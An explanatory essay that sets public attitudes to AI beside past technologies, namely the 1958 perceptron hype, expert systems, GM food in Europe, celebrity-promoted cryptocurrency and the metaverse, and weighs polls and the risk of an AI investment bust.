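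The crash didn't stop people from going online. Connecticut Public (2014), citing Pew's surveys, reports that the share of American adults who used the internet rose from 14% in 1995 to 87% in 2014. It was about half in 2000. But the share of online adults who thought the internet had been good for society fell from 76% in 2014 to 70% in 2018, according to Benton's *Declining Majority of Online Adults Say the Internet Has Been Good*. Online adults remained positive about its effect on them personally, so AI isn't the first technology that people rate as better for themselves than for society.

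### AI has disappointed people before

On 7 July 1958, the US Navy held a press conference in Washington about the perceptron, a machine designed by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt. It was an early neural network, a system that learns by adjusting the strength of connections between simple units. Rosenblatt demonstrated the idea on a general-purpose IBM computer. The next day, the *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected the machine to be able to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". On 13 July, the paper ran the headline "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself", according to Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning*.

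Rosenblatt had told reporters only that conscious machines were possible "in principle", but the headlines left out that qualification. He also exaggerated, writing in a magazine his laboratory published that summer that people were "about to witness the birth" of a machine that could recognize its surroundings without any human training (Rosenblatt, 1958). The finished machine, the Mark I, had 400 light sensors and did need training. It could tell squares from circles with 99.8% accuracy, and after 20 examples it could tell the letter X from the letter E every time, according to *The machine that learned too early* (2026). This was impressive for the time, but the machine could not walk or talk.

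The public couldn't buy or try a perceptron, so newspaper readers had no way to check the claims themselves. No large group of private investors stood to lose money either, because the Navy was paying.

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a mathematical critique of perceptrons in 1969, and funding for neural networks declined. In the usual account, their book proved that the approach couldn't work. The sociologist Mikel Olazaran argues that this "official" account arose because rival researchers, who programmed computers to manipulate symbols, were establishing themselves and needed to justify their choice. Minsky had built a neural network himself in 1951. He later recalled concluding that the idea was either bad or would take billions of neurons, which he couldn't afford. Interest in neural networks revived in the late 1980s, and they now run chatbots. They can recognize images and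 produce speech and text, but this took decades and enormously more computing power than Rosenblatt had.

The next boom was in expert systems, programs that applied rules collected from human specialists. The best-known, XCON, worked out which parts a customer's computer order needed. By 1986 it was saving its owner, Digital Equipment Corporation, an estimated $40 million a year. The industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988, according to Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence*. In 1982, Japan's government launched a ten-year project to build a new generation of intelligent computers.

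Many of the companies then failed. Expert systems could be useful for narrow tasks, but they were hard to keep up to date and couldn't learn from experience. In 1987, the market for the specialized computers that ran many of them collapsed as cheaper ordinary machines matched their performance. Customers were mostly businesses, so the public had little reason to accept or reject the technology. The boom's failure was also weak evidence of what AI would eventually do, because later systems worked differently.

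### Why Europeans rejected GM food

Companies and the US government promoted GM food by trying to inform people about its science and advantages. They assumed that people who understood these better would become less wary (Durant and Legge, 2005). Supporters promised higher harvests, less pesticide use and new crops for hungry countries. Shoppers in rich countries would get few of these benefits directly.

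*GM foods and the misperception of risk perception* (Gaskell, Allum and colleagues, 2004) tested whether Europeans opposed GM food mainly because they were afraid of it. It used a 1999 survey in 17 European countries that asked whether GM food would benefit many people and whether it posed a risk to future generations. Excluding people who answered "neutral" or "don't know" left 4,524 respondents.

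| Sees a benefit | Sees a risk | Share of respondents | Share of this group who would encourage GM food |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | 62% | 17% |
| Yes | Yes | 18% | 52% |
| Yes | No | 14% | 81% |
| No | No | 6% | 27% |

By far the largest group saw a risk in GM food but no benefit. People who saw neither were only 10 points more likely than this group to support GM food, while people who saw both were 35 points more likely. This suggests that a campaign that persuaded people GM food was safe, but not that it was useful, would have won few supporters.

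Gaskell and colleagues also found that perceived risk affected support more among people who saw benefits. Among those who strongly agreed that GM food was beneficial, the difference in support between people who saw the most and least risk was more than twice as large as among those who saw no benefit. The researchers suggest that people who see no point in a product don't bother to weigh its risks. By contrast, they say, people kept buying mobile phones despite worries about brain damage because the phones were useful.

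They call their conclusion tentative. People may have denied that GM food had benefits because they already disliked it. A later survey also casts some doubt on the conclusion. According to *European Consumers Not Tempted to GM Food*, a press release on Scoop, Europeans said they would refuse GM food even if it were cheaper, tasted better or contained less pesticide. Those questions were hypothetical, however, and some shoppers had behaved differently. From 1996, British supermarkets sold a clearly labelled GM tomato purée for less than the ordinary kind, and it sold well until opposition grew.

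GM food was cheap to try, but people learned little from eating it. They could taste GM tomato purée and see its price, but they couldn't judge its effects on farmland or on their health in 20 years.

In the same survey, 69% of Americans agreed that GM food was useful, compared with 46% of Europeans. The European Union approved no new GM crops between 1998 and 2004, and its farmers still grow very few. Farmers elsewhere planted about 190 million hectares of GM crops in 2019. Bayer paid $63 billion in 2018 for Monsanto, the leading seller of GM seeds, although Monsanto also sold weedkiller and ordinary seeds. GM crops therefore worked and made some investors rich, even though they were unwelcome in much of Europe.

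### Celebrities sold cryptocurrency

Promoters of cryptocurrencies, digital tokens such as bitcoin that people can trade without a bank, paid celebrities long before AI companies offered creators hundreds of thousands of dollars. The exchange Crypto.com hired Matt Damon for an advertisement in October 2021, and its rival FTX ran one with Larry David during the Super Bowl in February 2022. Smaller sellers paid for posts on social media.

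The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates investment markets, acted against several celebrities who had promoted crypto tokens without disclosing what they were paid.

| Promoter | Settlement | Undisclosed payment | Amount paid to settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floyd Mayweather, boxer | 2018 | $300,000 | About $615,000 |
| DJ Khaled, music producer | 2018 | $50,000 | About $153,000 |
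| Kim Kardashian, television personality | 2022 | $250,000 | $1.26 million |
| Paul Pierce, former basketball player | 2023 | Tokens worth over $244,000 | $1.4 million |

None of them admitted or denied the SEC's findings. Kardashian's Instagram post included the hashtag #ad, which told followers that someone had paid her. That wasn't enough, because the SEC treated the token she promoted, EthereumMax, as a security, and people who are paid to promote a security, such as a share, must also disclose how much they received. A creator who advertises a chatbot doesn't have to disclose the amount.

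Anyone could try cryptocurrency by buying a few dollars' worth, but their experience depended mostly on whether the price rose. Someone who bought bitcoin in early 2021 and sold that November might have thought it was wonderful, while someone who bought in November would have seen their investment lose most of its value within a year, as the price fell from nearly $69,000 to about $16,000. FTX collapsed in November 2022, leaving customers missing about $8 billion. Bitcoin passed $100,000 in December 2024, so people who held on made large gains, but investors in many smaller tokens never got their money back.

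All this advertising didn't win over most Americans. Pew found that 16% had ever invested in, traded or used cryptocurrency in 2021, and 17% in 2024. In the later survey, 63% had little or no confidence that the available ways of doing so were reliable and safe. Fewer people might have bought cryptocurrency without the celebrity campaigns.

The metaverse, a set of virtual worlds that people enter with a headset or computer, is a clearer example of a product few people wanted. Facebook changed its name to Meta in October 2021 to promote the idea and set up a $10 million fund for creators who built things in its virtual world, Horizon Worlds. Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg hoped the metaverse would reach a billion people within a decade. The Wall Street Journal reported in October 2022 that Horizon Worlds had fewer than 200,000 monthly users. Meta had originally aimed for 500,000 by the end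 of that year. The app was free, but users needed a headset that cost $300 or more.

Polls had looked more promising. In an Ipsos survey for the World Economic Forum in spring 2022, half of adults across 29 countries felt positive about using virtual or augmented reality in daily life. People can evidently like the idea of a product without wanting it enough to buy it. Meta's virtual and augmented reality division lost more than $57 billion between 2021 and 2024. The company's shares fell by 64% in 2022 but later recovered because its advertising business remained very profitable.

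### Trying AI is free and easy

People can check some claims about AI more easily than they could check claims about any of these earlier technologies. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, and anyone with a phone can try one for free. When a creator says that a chatbot writes good cover letters, her followers can test the claim in five minutes. Newspaper readers in 1958, by contrast, had to rely on the Navy's account of what a perceptron could do.

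A free trial helps much less in judging other claims. A Victorian who enjoyed a train ride learned that trains worked, but not whether the railway's shares were worth £120. A student whose chatbot explains calculus well can't tell whether OpenAI will make a profit or whether AI will eliminate her future job. She may also misjudge how much the chatbot helps her, as the programmers in METR's first trial did with their AI tools.

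Paid promotion of chatbots is less dangerous to followers than promotion of cryptocurrency was, because people can lose their savings on a worthless token but only an evening or perhaps $20 on a disappointing chatbot. Courses that promise an income from AI are more like the tokens, because buyers pay a lot for a return that may never come.

### Investors could still lose money

AI, like the railways and the internet, requires expensive infrastructure. Warren and Gildea (2026), in *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI*, report that three in four booms that required physical construction ended in a bust. Gildea found about 200 such booms among nearly 800 technologies. In the busts, share prices fell by a median of 58% within three years of their peak. The three-in-four figure is only a rough guide to the odds of a bust, because deciding which episodes count as booms is partly a matter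 of judgement.

Capital spending by the four largest American spenders is forecast to be a little over 2% of US GDP in 2026, well below the 7.3% that Britain spent on railways in 1847. But a Brookings Institution paper projects that the AI build-out will take a larger share of the economy than the US railroad boom did, which ended in 1873 with more than 100 bankruptcies and a five-year depression, according to Tiarsmith (2026), in *By 1873, The Railroad Boom Had Built Some Of The Largest Fortunes*.

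AI has more paying customers than most earlier booms had at this stage. Warren and Gildea estimate that revenue from AI infrastructure covers 143% of the yearly cost of the data centres now in service. The journalist Derek Thompson, who had believed AI was a bubble, became less sure in 2026 because revenue was growing so fast. But Warren and Gildea calculate that to cover the data centres committed for the next two years, revenue must grow by 64% a year, reaching about 2.7 times its current level. Fast growth does not guarantee a return, since railway revenue doubled in five years and investors still lost money.

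A crash in AI shares could also hurt people who use AI. Companies that lose money on free chatbots might restrict them or charge more. AI chips become outdated within a few years, while railway track and fibre-optic cable remained useful for decades after investors gave up on them, so a long slump in AI would leave less usable equipment behind.

### Is opinion of AI unusually negative?

Americans are much more negative about AI than they were about the internet when it was about equally widespread. No polls exist for the railways, and AI's earlier booms provide little basis for comparison because so few people used the products.

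| Technology (US adults) | How many used it | What people said |
|---|---|---|
| Internet | About half (2000) | 69% called it a change for the better (1999) |
| GM food | Unknown, as most wasn't labelled | 69% agreed it was useful (1999) |
| Cryptocurrency | 17% had ever used it (2024) | 63% had little or no confidence in it (2024) |
| AI | 49% used chatbots (February 2026) | 42% called it good for society, 57% bad (October 2026) |

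Differences in question wording are unlikely to explain the whole gap between opinions of the internet and of AI. The 42% comes from the Ipsos poll, which offered no middle answer and was the most favourable to AI of the five polls Roser compared. Pew's 1999 survey evidently let people avoid taking sides, since about a quarter said fertility drugs were neither a change for the better nor for the worse. Even when Ipsos asked respondents about AI's effect on them personally, only half called it good.

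Lack of experience doesn't explain the gap either. About half of American adults were not yet online in 1999, so many who praised the internet can't have been using it. Young adults were also the internet's strongest supporters, but today they are the most likely to use chatbots and the most likely to expect AI to harm society.

Some of the gap may reflect the times more than the technology. The 1999 survey took place during a long economic boom, before Americans had experienced social media. In 2020, 64% of Americans told Pew that social media had a mostly negative effect on the country, though most of them used it. AI therefore looks less unusual than it does when compared only with the internet. But social media's growth had already slowed by 2020, while chatbot use is still rising quickly. In the available polls, AI is the only one of these technologies that more Americans called bad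 than good while large numbers of them were starting to use it.

GM food was also unpopular in Europe, but seemingly for different reasons. Only 18% of the Europeans in Gaskell and colleagues' analysis saw both benefits and risks in it. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's July 2026 survey, at least 74% of each political group rated AI somewhat beneficial or better and at least 84% rated it somewhat risky or worse, so at least 58% of each group must have seen both (74 + 84 − 100). The questions differ, and "somewhat" is a low threshold, but few Americans seem to think AI has no benefits.

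If the finding about GM food also applies to AI, risk should matter a great deal to people who already find AI useful, because they have a reason to weigh it. A video of a chatbot planning dinner would only confirm what they already believe. Gaskell, in *Agricultural Biotech And Public Attitudes In The EU*, calls usefulness a precondition for support, which means people could find a technology useful and still oppose it.

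Europeans who disliked GM food could also avoid it more easily than Americans can avoid AI. Shoppers could check the label and buy another product, and supermarkets noticed when enough people did. An employee whose company adopts AI, or someone whose search engine puts an AI summary above every result, may not have that choice. Growing use is therefore weaker evidence of approval for AI than it was for the railways, because rail passengers had to buy a ticket.
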